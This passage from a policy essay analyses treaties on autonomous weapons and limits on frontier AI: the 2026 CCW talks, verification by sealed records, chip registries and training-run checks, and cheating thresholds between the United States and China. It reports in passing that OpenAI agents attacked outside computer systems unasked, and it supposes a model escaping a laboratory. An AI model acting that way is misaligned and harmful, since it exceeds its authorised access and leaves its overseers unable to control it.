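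The argument has since spread to rules much weaker than a ban. At a summit on military AI in La Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, fewer than half of the countries present signed a non-binding commitment to human oversight, risk assessment and testing. The United States and China both declined, though the United States had signed earlier versions. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma". The Conversation's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* (2026) explains this as a fear of accepting limits that "a less conscientious enemy" could exploit.

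In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, but if both defect, both end up worse off than if they had held back. Brekelmans's comparison therefore explains why countries won't hold back on their own. It is also a reason to want an enforceable agreement, since both sides would gain from one.

### The replies

As with the earlier bans, the commission's forecast counts against a treaty only if the United States would lose something important by complying. Supporters of a treaty could make this argument, but they mostly make a different one.

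At a preparatory session in September 2026, New Zealand argued that a binding treaty would set common standards and strengthen compliance with the existing laws of war (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, automatic transcript). Austria warned against "a myriad of national approaches". On this view, a treaty is useful even if some states break it, because it defines what counts as a breach. Others add that rules could slow the spread of the weapons to smaller armies and armed groups.

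These arguments are reasonable, but they don't settle what an officer should do if the enemy's drones start choosing their own targets. Under the Geneva Protocol, parties could respond to a gas attack in kind because they could keep the weapon. Supporters of an autonomous weapons treaty have said much less about what a complying state may keep in reserve.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Between 2024 and 2026 a group of government experts met formally for 30 days to draft possible elements of an agreement. Under its mandate, quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), the group was not to prejudge the nature of the instrument. It adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Governments agreed on a description of lethal autonomous weapons, which they had failed to do for years, and on the need for "control and human judgment"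 in using them.

Brazil, Ireland and Norway complained that the final text had lost several requirements, including that weapons be predictable, reliable and traceable. A weapon is traceable if investigators can establish afterwards what it did and who was responsible. American and Russian negotiators had removed several safeguards, according to a Washington Post report relayed in NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026).

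Supporters thought the report was still enough to begin negotiating. In October Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of talks and a draft protocol in 2027. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee at the November conference, suggested 30 days over two years and a draft protocol by 2028. On 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW to move to negotiations. The five against were the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty.

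Russia blocked the Review Conference's agenda on the opening day, 16 November. The week before, it had stalled two smaller CCW meetings by demanding that observers speak only at the end of the day and avoid politics. Its main target was the European Union, which had used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine.

When the delegates reached the substance, a clear majority supported Schialer's proposal. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) is the main source for what happened next, because the delegates bargained behind closed doors. By Thursday evening some delegations wanted "consider and formulate" instead of "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" instead of "protocol". On Friday the supporters gradually gave up the promise of a binding protocol. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning the text included a proposal to negotiate "an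 instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions, and by half past three the text contained neither.

The final mandate is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. According to Jurist, states will decide whether the instrument will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework only after drafting it. Any party can still block that decision. The conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

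Accounts differ on how responsible the United States was for this. Løvold blames both countries. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) reports that diplomats told the Guardian Russia was deliberately stalling while American delegates looked for a text everyone could accept. Both accounts can be right, because the United States preferred voluntary norms to a treaty, and Russia's resistance spared it from having to block one alone.

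### What seven governments supported

The press accounts are confusing partly because a government can want negotiations without wanting to be bound by the result. For example, Bot Mutiny's summary of the Guardian counts European and NATO states among those open to a new protocol, then lists Britain, France and Germany among those that wanted a non-binding agreement. The governments' own statements from September are vaguer than either description.

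| Country | What it said in September | Later evidence | Most likely position |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Supports developing rules within the CCW, under a mandate acceptable to all | Reportedly willing to have a protocol | Open to rules, with no public promise in September to be bound |
| India | Wants time to "continue deliberations" and no stigma on new technology | None found | More discussion before any negotiation |
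| Israel | Ready for constructive discussion under a future mandate | Voted against the October resolution | Against moving to negotiations |
| Iran | Did not speak in the session | Reportedly willing to have a protocol | Uncertain, since it rests on one press report |
| France | The new mandate "could be" one for negotiating an instrument | Reportedly preferred a non-binding text | For negotiations, without insisting on a treaty |
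| Germany | Wants to deepen work on "a meaningful instrument" | Reportedly preferred a non-binding text | For an instrument, probably a non-binding one |
| United Kingdom | Wants a mandate that builds on the report and keeps broad support | Reportedly preferred a non-binding text | For more work in the CCW, probably towards a non-binding text |

The September statements don't show what these delegations said in the closed meetings two months later, and some may have changed their positions. France and China also committed to less than their positions suggest. France was ready to accept any mandate that could win consensus, which in practice gave Russia a veto. China has said for years that it would support a ban, but its 2018 position paper defined the weapons very narrowly, as ones that can't be stopped once started and can learn beyond what their makers expected. Few armies would want such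 a weapon, and China could comply with a ban on them while building nearly any autonomous drone it liked.

### Public reasons and private fears

More than two dozen governments spoke in the September session, and none said another country would sign a treaty and cheat. Russia argued that existing law fully covers weapons that use AI, that there was no convincing case for new restrictions, and that such weapons could reduce the harm war does. It also wanted each state to decide for itself how humans should control them. The United States said experts needed more time on legal and technical questions, and suggested that countries voluntarily exchange information about their practice. India said countries "inhabit different security realities".

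Singapore came closest to the sceptics' argument when it said that a binding treaty would hardly be effective if the states most capable of developing the weapons stayed out. Like critics of the mine treaty in 1997, it was predicting that states would not join.

Governments may fear cheating even if their diplomats don't mention it, since diplomats who need everyone's consent have good reason not to call one another liars. The American commission shows that the fear exists in Washington. But a government whose main worry was cheating would probably ask for stronger ways to detect it. Instead, the experts' text lost its requirement that weapons be traceable, and in September neither the United States nor Russia asked for inspections. They might answer that detailed records would reveal too much about their weapons, the problem Coe and Vaynman describe, but the simpler explanation is that both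 countries want the weapons.

Russia's conduct also fits the commission's forecast badly. A government that planned to sign a treaty and ignore it would have little reason to spend a night removing the word "negotiate". The Soviet Union, by contrast, helped draft the Biological Weapons Convention that it broke. Russia may still join a treaty and cheat, but for now the better forecast is that it won't join one. The commission's prediction remains untested for China.

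### How far the earlier bans apply

The ban on blinding lasers, which campaigners often cite, is a weak precedent for banning autonomous weapons. Those lasers were separate devices of doubtful use, and few armies had any. Autonomy is largely software, which armies can add to weapons they already own in huge numbers.

A typical small attack drone in Ukraine carries a camera, a radio and an explosive, and a pilot steers it by watching the video. Jamming often breaks the radio link in the last few hundred metres. If the drone has a cheap onboard computer, image-recognition software can keep it on the vehicle the pilot chose, so a human has still selected the target. If programmers let similar software look for a vehicle by itself, the drone becomes an autonomous weapon, though it may look exactly the same from the outside.

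Armies have used simpler autonomous weapons for decades. Warships carry guns that can fire on incoming missiles automatically, and since the 1990s Israel has sold the Harpy, a small aircraft that circles until it detects a radar and dives into it. In 2021 UN investigators reported that drones able to attack without a link to an operator had hunted retreating fighters in Libya, though they did not establish that the drones had acted autonomously. Activists quoted in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) say that drones able to strike independently have been used in some conflicts but that no army has introduced them widely.

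Autonomous weapons are useful and already in service, as gas was in 1925 and mines were in 1997. Crootof, who thought the usefulness of weapons was the main reason past bans failed, doubted in 2015 that a complete ban on autonomous weapons would succeed.

Wan and colleagues instead compare autonomous weapons to biological weapons, because a state can develop autonomous weapons on civilian equipment and use a model built for logistics to choose targets. The comparison fits secret development, which would be easy, but it fits use poorly. The Soviet Union hid its germ weapons for years partly because it never used them in war. An army would have to send autonomous drones into battle in large numbers for them to matter, and the enemy could then film them and collect the wreckage, so hiding their use would be much harder than hiding their development.

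Software also changes how much a complying state loses if an enemy cheats. In the opening example, the ban was worth having if the chance of cheating was below 40 per cent. A country that caught an enemy using autonomous drones might be able to convert its own drones within weeks. If that cut the loss from 6 to 2, the threshold would rise to 67 per cent.

But a country could convert its drones that quickly only if it had already written and tested the software. A treaty would have to permit that work, and the other side might mistake it for cheating. The estimate would also be far too low if autonomous weapons let an attacker win before the victim could respond. Nobody has yet shown that they can, and their effect on wars over the next decade is hard to predict. A treaty that banned using the weapons but allowed countries to prepare them would at least leave a country that complied less exposed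 than a ban on possessing them.

### Which rules could be checked

Scharre and Lamberth suggest basing AI rules on things inspectors can observe, such as a weapon's physical features or behaviour, because inspectors cannot see what software it runs. The proposals in the CCW differ a good deal in how far they do this.

| Possible rule | What might reveal a breach | How a state could hide one | Prospects |
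|---|---|---|---|
| No autonomous attacks on people | Wreckage, captured software, many strikes where remote control was impossible | Say that a pilot chose each target | Fair, after heavy use in war |
| A human approves each attack and the state keeps a record | Missing or altered records | Invent approvals, or approve without looking | Fair, if the state opens its records |
| No autonomous weapons in certain places, such as cities or borders | Satellite images of fixed guns, wreckage, witnesses | Say that the weapon was under remote control | Good for finding fixed guns, poor for showing how they operate |
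| Weapons must be predictable and well tested | Test results that the state shares | Share only the good results | Depends on the state |
| No developing or keeping the software | Defectors and leaks | Copy the files, or call the work civilian | Very poor |

The ICRC wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. This rule is simpler than most because it does not require a machine to tell soldiers from civilians. A single strike would seldom prove a breach, because a drone flown by a pilot can do the same damage. A pattern might be more convincing. Investigators would have good grounds for suspicion if drones kept chasing individual soldiers through heavy jamming with no radio signal and no trailing fibre-optic cable, which some pilots in Ukraine use instead of radio. Engineers could also examine the computers of drones that failed to explode, unless the makers had encrypted or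 wiped them.

Records could settle more cases. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that armies store evidence of the human decision behind each attack and seal it with a cryptographic hash, a short code that no longer matches the file if anyone alters it. An army could keep the file secret and give only the code to an international body. If another party later questioned an attack, the army would produce the file for that attack alone, and inspectors would check it against the code.

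This would greatly reduce the conflict between inspection and secrecy. Inspectors who read a drone's targeting software might learn how to fool it, but they would learn much less from the record of one old strike. But the scheme has gaps. The code shows that nobody has changed a file since the army lodged it, but not that the file was genuine when lodged. It also can't show that the person who approved an attack thought about it. According to The Conversation, operators who grow used to a system may start to approve whatever it recommends. A state at war might also stop sending the codes, though that would at least be an open violation.

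These methods work mostly after an attack, so they would do little to stop a country from preparing in secret. As with anti-satellite tests, other countries can judge what a state does much more easily than what weapons it has. But they can see a satellite break up, whereas showing that a strike was autonomous takes an investigation, and investigators in a war zone need access and time.

### A treaty without the main powers

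In November 2026 some supporters concluded that they should give up on the CCW. Løvold wrote that states serious about protecting people from AI weapons would have to look elsewhere. Løvold (2026), in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*, reports that the head of the Norwegian Red Cross had urged Norway before the conference to prepare a parallel process. She had in mind the mine treaty and the 2008 cluster munitions treaty.

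Wan and colleagues also recommend this route. They attribute the success of the cluster munitions talks to a shared goal, a two-year deadline, voting and the involvement of civil society groups. More than 100 countries have joined the resulting treaty, but the United States, Russia, China and Ukraine have not. Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions in their war. Lithuania left the treaty in March 2025, the same year it left the mine treaty.

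Many governments want to keep the talks in the CCW. South Africa, which supports negotiations, warned in September that splitting the work among several forums would deepen divisions. India and South Korea gave similar warnings, and Russia called discussion elsewhere counterproductive. Some of these warnings are self-serving, since any party to the CCW can block a result there. South Africa's is harder to dismiss because the main military powers take part in the CCW.

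A treaty banning autonomous weapons would have plenty of founding members. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's own count, which includes governments that are merely open to the idea. But a promise from a country that never meant to build the weapons changes little, a point Downs and his colleagues made about treaties in general. The countries that feel most threatened by Russia have just left the mine treaty, and they would be unlikely to give up autonomous drones.

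A country that gives up mines also spares its own farmers, whatever its enemies do, because mines can stay dangerous in the ground for a generation. Autonomous drones don't usually remain a danger for that long, so a country gains less by giving them up alone. Its decision depends more on what its enemies do, so the argument that they will cheat has more force than it does for mines.

Stigma might still restrain some outsiders, as it probably did with the trade in mines. Autonomous weapons would be harder to control this way because their parts, such as cameras and processors, are ordinary goods, and their software can cross borders over the internet. A treaty could have more influence through alliances. Belgium and Norway, both NATO members, support negotiations. If they promised not to help anyone use autonomous weapons against people, American commanders would have to account for that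 when planning joint operations with them.

The main powers could also deal with one another directly. According to Bot Mutiny, the United States told the conference that Presidents Trump and Xi had discussed human control of autonomous weapons that same week. Two governments can agree on narrow limits, such as keeping autonomous weapons away from each other's ships, more easily than 128 can agree on a protocol. The United States and China would also each value the other's restraint more than any other country's.

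Countries that want a treaty could negotiate one among themselves in 2027 and still attend the CCW talks in Geneva, and the threat of a rival treaty might make the CCW move faster. If their treaty banned autonomous attacks against people and required sealed records of human approval, they could check each other's compliance, and other countries could join later. The ban would not protect Ukrainian soldiers from Russian drones, and its supporters would be unwise to suggest otherwise.

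## The argument against limits on frontier AI

A treaty among smaller countries might help limit autonomous weapons, but it would do very little to limit frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, because companies in the United States and China develop nearly all of these models. A useful limit therefore needs both governments to agree, and opponents in each country can argue that the other would cheat.

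Governments could halt the training of more powerful models, cap the computing power used for any one model, or require companies to pause for safety tests before each advance. No treaty imposes any of these limits, so neither country has yet made a treaty commitment that it could break.

### The case that China would carry on

In May 2025 the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked Vice President JD Vance whether the American government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know. He worried that if the United States paused and China did not, Americans would end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

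Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) that if companies in democratic countries stopped or slowed AI development, "authoritarian countries would simply keep going". He thought AI was worth too much to those countries, and he did not see how anyone could persuade them to stop without a "meaningful enforcement mechanism".

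Both men mainly predicted that countries would not join, which everyone would see. Secret violations are harder to deal with, since a government could sign an agreement and then train a powerful model in a hidden data centre.

By September 2026 Amodei himself wanted a slowdown. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026): AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, and that democratic countries agree on a pace and try to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly backed him.

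Amodei still makes the argument about China. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because, in his view, authoritarian states must not build AI first. His case for slowing down without stopping depends on the American lead. In a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, he discussed using part of that lead for safety, and the dilemma they would face if the two countries were level.

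Some critics think even a slowdown would help China too much. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sides with President Trump, who wants no slowdown. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot stop while China continues. But he finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated" and asks how a marginal advantage in one model would become military domination. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of wanting to concentrate power in Anthropic. That may be a reason to distrust Amodei's plan, but it doesn't affect whether China would comply.

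China has reasons for distrust too. Amodei wants talks with Beijing while "holding the line on export controls", and his policy chief, Sarah Heck, wants to block sales of the most advanced chips to "adversarial nations like China". A Chinese official could reasonably see this as a plan to keep China in second place. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, says China is "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American firms (The News International, *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?*, 2026). In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) also expects China to refuse any deal that leaves it permanently behind. He wants the United States to threaten trade restrictions to get a deal that binds both countries.

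A Chinese sceptic could add that the United States openly left the ABM Treaty in 2002, the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018 and the INF Treaty in 2019. If China had slowed its AI work in return for an American promise, and the United States then withdrew just as openly, China would still have lost time.

### What the two governments have done

In September 2025 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies "to assert centralized control and global governance of AI". A year later Trump said he would never "stifle" AI. On 29 September 2026 he and six technology executives signed a voluntary accord (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The companies promised internal controls, an independent auditor and a board committee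 to read the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding".

The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that Trump also rejected such cooperation, despite progress at a summit with President Xi. Yet the White House had taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The administration seems willing to exchange warnings without accepting limits.

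China's government has been more supportive of global rules in general. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI, and Chinese officials regularly say the United Nations should lead. But in September 2026 Beijing rejected the idea of an American-led slowdown and released its own updated risk framework. It has not publicly offered to limit how powerful Chinese models may become.

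On 9 November 2026 the leaders of nine countries, including France, Britain, Japan and Canada, signed the Paris Call along with nine companies. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) commits them to shared methods for evaluating frontier models, early warnings about serious incidents and protected channels for whistleblowers. Developers also promised to be able to shut down their own models, even during training. But they will support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the text sets no limit on what anyone may build. According to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026), the French group CeSIA said that the text lacks teeth. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed, but the United States, China and Chinese companies did not.

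Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). He had warned in September that voluntary pauses would not solve the problem if they were "isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied" (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). Neither the United States nor China appears to have formally responded by early December. Their past statements suggest that the United States would object to UN oversight, and that China would accept a UN role more readily than a limit on its own companies.

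All this suggests that both governments will be slow to join, but it is poor evidence about whether either would cheat. China's continued work on AI does not show that it would break a limit, any more than American work shows that the United States would.

### How far ahead is the United States?

The size of the American lead determines how long the United States could slow down, or fail to notice cheating, before it fell behind. The lead is hard to define precisely. Bauschard asks which capabilities it is supposed to cover, "by how much, and for how long".

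Outsiders can compare only the models companies have released, and companies in both countries may be holding stronger ones back. A published comparison could therefore overstate or understate the lead.

At the launch of a government chatbot in September, Trump said that "we're leading by a lot" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*). If he is right, a modest slowdown is less dangerous than he suggests. *America First*, a response to recent calls for pacing, goes further and claims that only one country can produce a frontier model. It asks whether the United States could slow down without any agreement, since the case for an agreement assumes that China might otherwise overtake it. A lead of only a few months would not leave time for much of a pause, but it might leave time for better testing. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI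 Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety measures would affect the race so little that "even the sign is uncertain".

### Counting chips and watching data centres

Training a frontier model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, which many proposals would limit. The total is roughly

number of chips × useful operations per chip per second × seconds of training.

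Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would ban training with more than about 10²⁴ operations, far less than companies use now. A thousand H100s, chips that the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022, would reach that limit in about 30 days, with each performing about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The agreement would also put any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s under monitoring. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach the limit.

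Inspectors would first need a list of chips. Each manufacturer would record a serial number for every advanced chip it made, and each buyer would declare where the chip was and report any sale. Inspectors would then visit the declared sites and check a random sample of chips. The chips could also help confirm their location by answering signals from a server at a known place. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be within about 150 kilometres of the server.

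The obvious weakness is that some chips would never reach the list. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. China also makes its own chips, designed by companies such as Huawei, so a complete count would require access to Chinese factories. Chips sold before the count began would be a problem in every country.

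Large data centres are easier to find than single chips. Analysts can look for new buildings, cooling equipment and power lines in satellite images, then compare what they find with electricity records and the declared number of chips. They may still miss a cluster inside an ordinary-looking data centre, or several small clusters that work together. Satellite images also can't show whether a data centre's chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

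A country can also rent computing power abroad. Chinese companies have used Nvidia chips in foreign data centres without importing them. A new American rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the rule in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*.

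Enforcing the rule requires finding out who uses a data centre as well as who owns it, and enforcing a treaty would require the same information. But the rule restricts only China, so China has no reason to help. The rule also gives Chinese companies another reason to develop chips that American officials can't track.

### Checking a training run

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they need to know what the chips did. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check this in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after an AI model. In outline, it works like this:

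1. During training, each chip occasionally stores a short code calculated from the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) at that moment.
2. The company keeps a record of the run, including its data, its program and copies of the weights at different stages.
3. Inspectors collect the codes from a random sample of chips and ask the company which run each code came from.
4. They repeat a few short stretches of that run and check that one saved stage really leads to the next.
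5. They add up the operations and see whether the run stayed within the limit.

If a company used 1 per cent of its declared chips for a secret run, a random check of 300 declared chips would include at least one of them about 95 per cent of the time, because 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95. The check works only if the chips are on the list and the company cannot alter the stored codes.

Repeating part of a run could also reveal trade secrets, which raises the same trade-off between inspection and secrecy that Coe and Vaynman described. One solution is to check the run on the company's premises, using a computer that both sides have examined and that reports only whether the run passed. But building a computer that American and Chinese intelligence agencies would both trust may be harder than writing the treaty.

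Inspectors on site can look for undeclared equipment, compare staff numbers with declared projects and interview engineers. The evaluators Amodei proposes would go further, with access like an employee's and a duty to report incidents. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, but neither its own plan nor the White House accord gives Chinese inspectors access to American companies.

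Whistleblowers could reveal what inspectors miss, because a secret frontier project would need many skilled people and some of them might object to it. Vladimir Pasechnik exposed the Soviet germ programme, but only after Biopreparat had been running for about 15 years. The Paris Call promises to protect whistleblowers, but that would do little for an engineer in a Chinese military laboratory or a classified American one.

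Two problems would remain even if inspectors found every chip. The first is that engineers keep finding better algorithms, which get the same performance from less computing. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing needed halved about every eight months. At that rate, a company could get the same result with one eighth of the computing after two years. A cap on computing would therefore have to be lowered regularly. Research on algorithms is also harder to monitor than a full training run because it needs far fewer chips.

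Models that already exist are another problem for limits on frontier AI. Nobody can recall a model's weights once people around the world have downloaded them, and users can remove its safeguards or train it further on a modest computing cluster. Even a closed model fits on ordinary storage drives, and a country that stole one could gain months of progress without a large training run for inspectors to find.

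Much of this equipment is also untested. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six partly independent methods, some using devices on the chips and others relying on people, but warns that many of the necessary technologies don't exist yet or haven't been tested against serious attempts to defeat them. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination. IFP, an American think tank, proposes using the existing dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. This preparation would be useful even to a government that doubts it will ever want a limit, because the government could not build a verification system quickly in a crisis.

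### Catching a cheat sooner

Under the opening formula, a limit is worth having if the chance of cheating is below G/(G + L). For frontier AI, G would include more time to make the models safe. L would depend largely on how far the complying country fell behind before it discovered the cheating and restarted its own work.

Suppose the complying country begins three months ahead. It stops, while its rival continues in secret and makes a month's progress every month. After discovering the cheating, the complying country needs two months to restart. G is still 4, and the complying country loses 1 for each month it ends up behind.

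If detection takes 13 months, the rival has 15 months to work. It wipes out the three-month lead and finishes 12 months ahead, so L is 12 and the threshold is 4/16, or 25 per cent. If detection takes five months, L falls to 4 and the threshold rises to 50 per cent, so the complying country could accept twice the risk of cheating.

| Time to detection | Tolerable chance of cheating, 3-month lead | The same, 6-month lead | 3-month lead, but the cheat progresses twice as fast |
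|---|---|---|---|
| 13 months | 25% | 31% | 13% |
| 5 months | 50% | 80% | 27% |
| 2 months | 80% | Any | 44% |

These numbers are invented, and the model leaves out any harm from losing the original lead. The last column shows why Amodei's worry about AI speeding up its own development matters. If the rival's secret work goes twice as fast, inspectors who need five months to find it are little better than slow inspectors were before. If the rival could gain permanent military control in four months, finding out in the fifth would be useless.

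Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a pact could work without trust if it had shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. The formula supports her on trust, since each side only needs to think cheating is unlikely enough. But a government must also be willing to act on a warning. An American president who had staked his reputation on a deal with Xi might wait for better evidence, as Dodge would predict, and each month of waiting would do as much harm as a month's delay in detecting the cheating.

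The complying country could restart faster if it kept its research teams together and used its chips for permitted work. But the other side could do the same, and both could then break out of the limits quickly. Penalties would help deter that. The United States could threaten to cut off chips, but the November rule and earlier export controls already restrict them, which weakens the threat. It could still offer to relax those restrictions in return for inspections.

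### How frontier AI differs from the earlier weapons

Poison gas was never the main product of a large civilian industry, so the Chemical Weapons Convention let chemical companies go on selling nearly everything they made. A limit on frontier AI would restrict the industry's main product, and American technology companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres to develop and run it. Governments would therefore have stronger reasons to refuse a limit than they had to keep blinding lasers, and the record of past bans may make agreement look easier than it would be.

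But commercial gain is a poor reason to cheat in secret, because a company that sold access to a much better model than the limit allowed would reveal its violation. A secret model would be useful mainly for things its owner could also keep quiet, such as military planning, hacking or developing another model. Those uses may be valuable enough to motivate cheating.

The six earlier episodes also included no weapon that clearly could have decided a war by itself. The belief that frontier AI might do so has shaped American policy for years. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the Biden administration's chip controls partly to the idea that the first country to reach general AI would gain irreversible dominance. If that idea is right, L could be so large that even a small chance of cheating would rule out a limit. Bauschard is right to ask for the missing steps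 between general AI and dominance, since a country also needs factories, energy and soldiers to turn an AI model into military power. We can't settle whether general AI would bring such dominance by counting violations of past bans, such as the one on mustard gas.

Breakout could also be faster. Finland has to buy or make new mines before it can lay them, but an AI company obeying a limit still has its chips, engineers and data, so it could start a forbidden run immediately. A limit that left large clusters in private hands would need nearly continuous monitoring, which none of the six earlier agreements required.

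The supply of chips is the best reason to think that the record of past weapons bans is too pessimistic a guide to limits on AI. Many countries can make poison gas from common ingredients, but one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest details. Inspectors could account for most new AI chips by watching a handful of factories, which was never possible for chlorine. This advantage may not last, because export restrictions encourage China to build a separate supply.

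A side that cheated might also endanger itself. The OpenAI agents that attacked outside systems did so against the company's wishes. Fewer outsiders would be able to notice such behaviour in a secret project, and its managers would be under pressure to hurry. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that if a race could end with nobody in control, each side does better by holding back as long as it trusts the other to do the same. Cheating would then be much less tempting than in a prisoner's dilemma.

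That depends on leaders believing in the danger. Moscow accepted risks to its own people from germ weapons and satellite debris, and a government confident in its engineers might accept similar risks from AI. A country that complied with the limits would be exposed as well, since a system that escaped from a Chinese laboratory could attack American computers.

The danger therefore lowers the chance of cheating but raises the harm if it happens. If it cut the chance from 60 to 30 per cent and doubled L from 4 to 8, the threshold would fall from 50 to 33 per cent, and a limit would become worth having, though only just.
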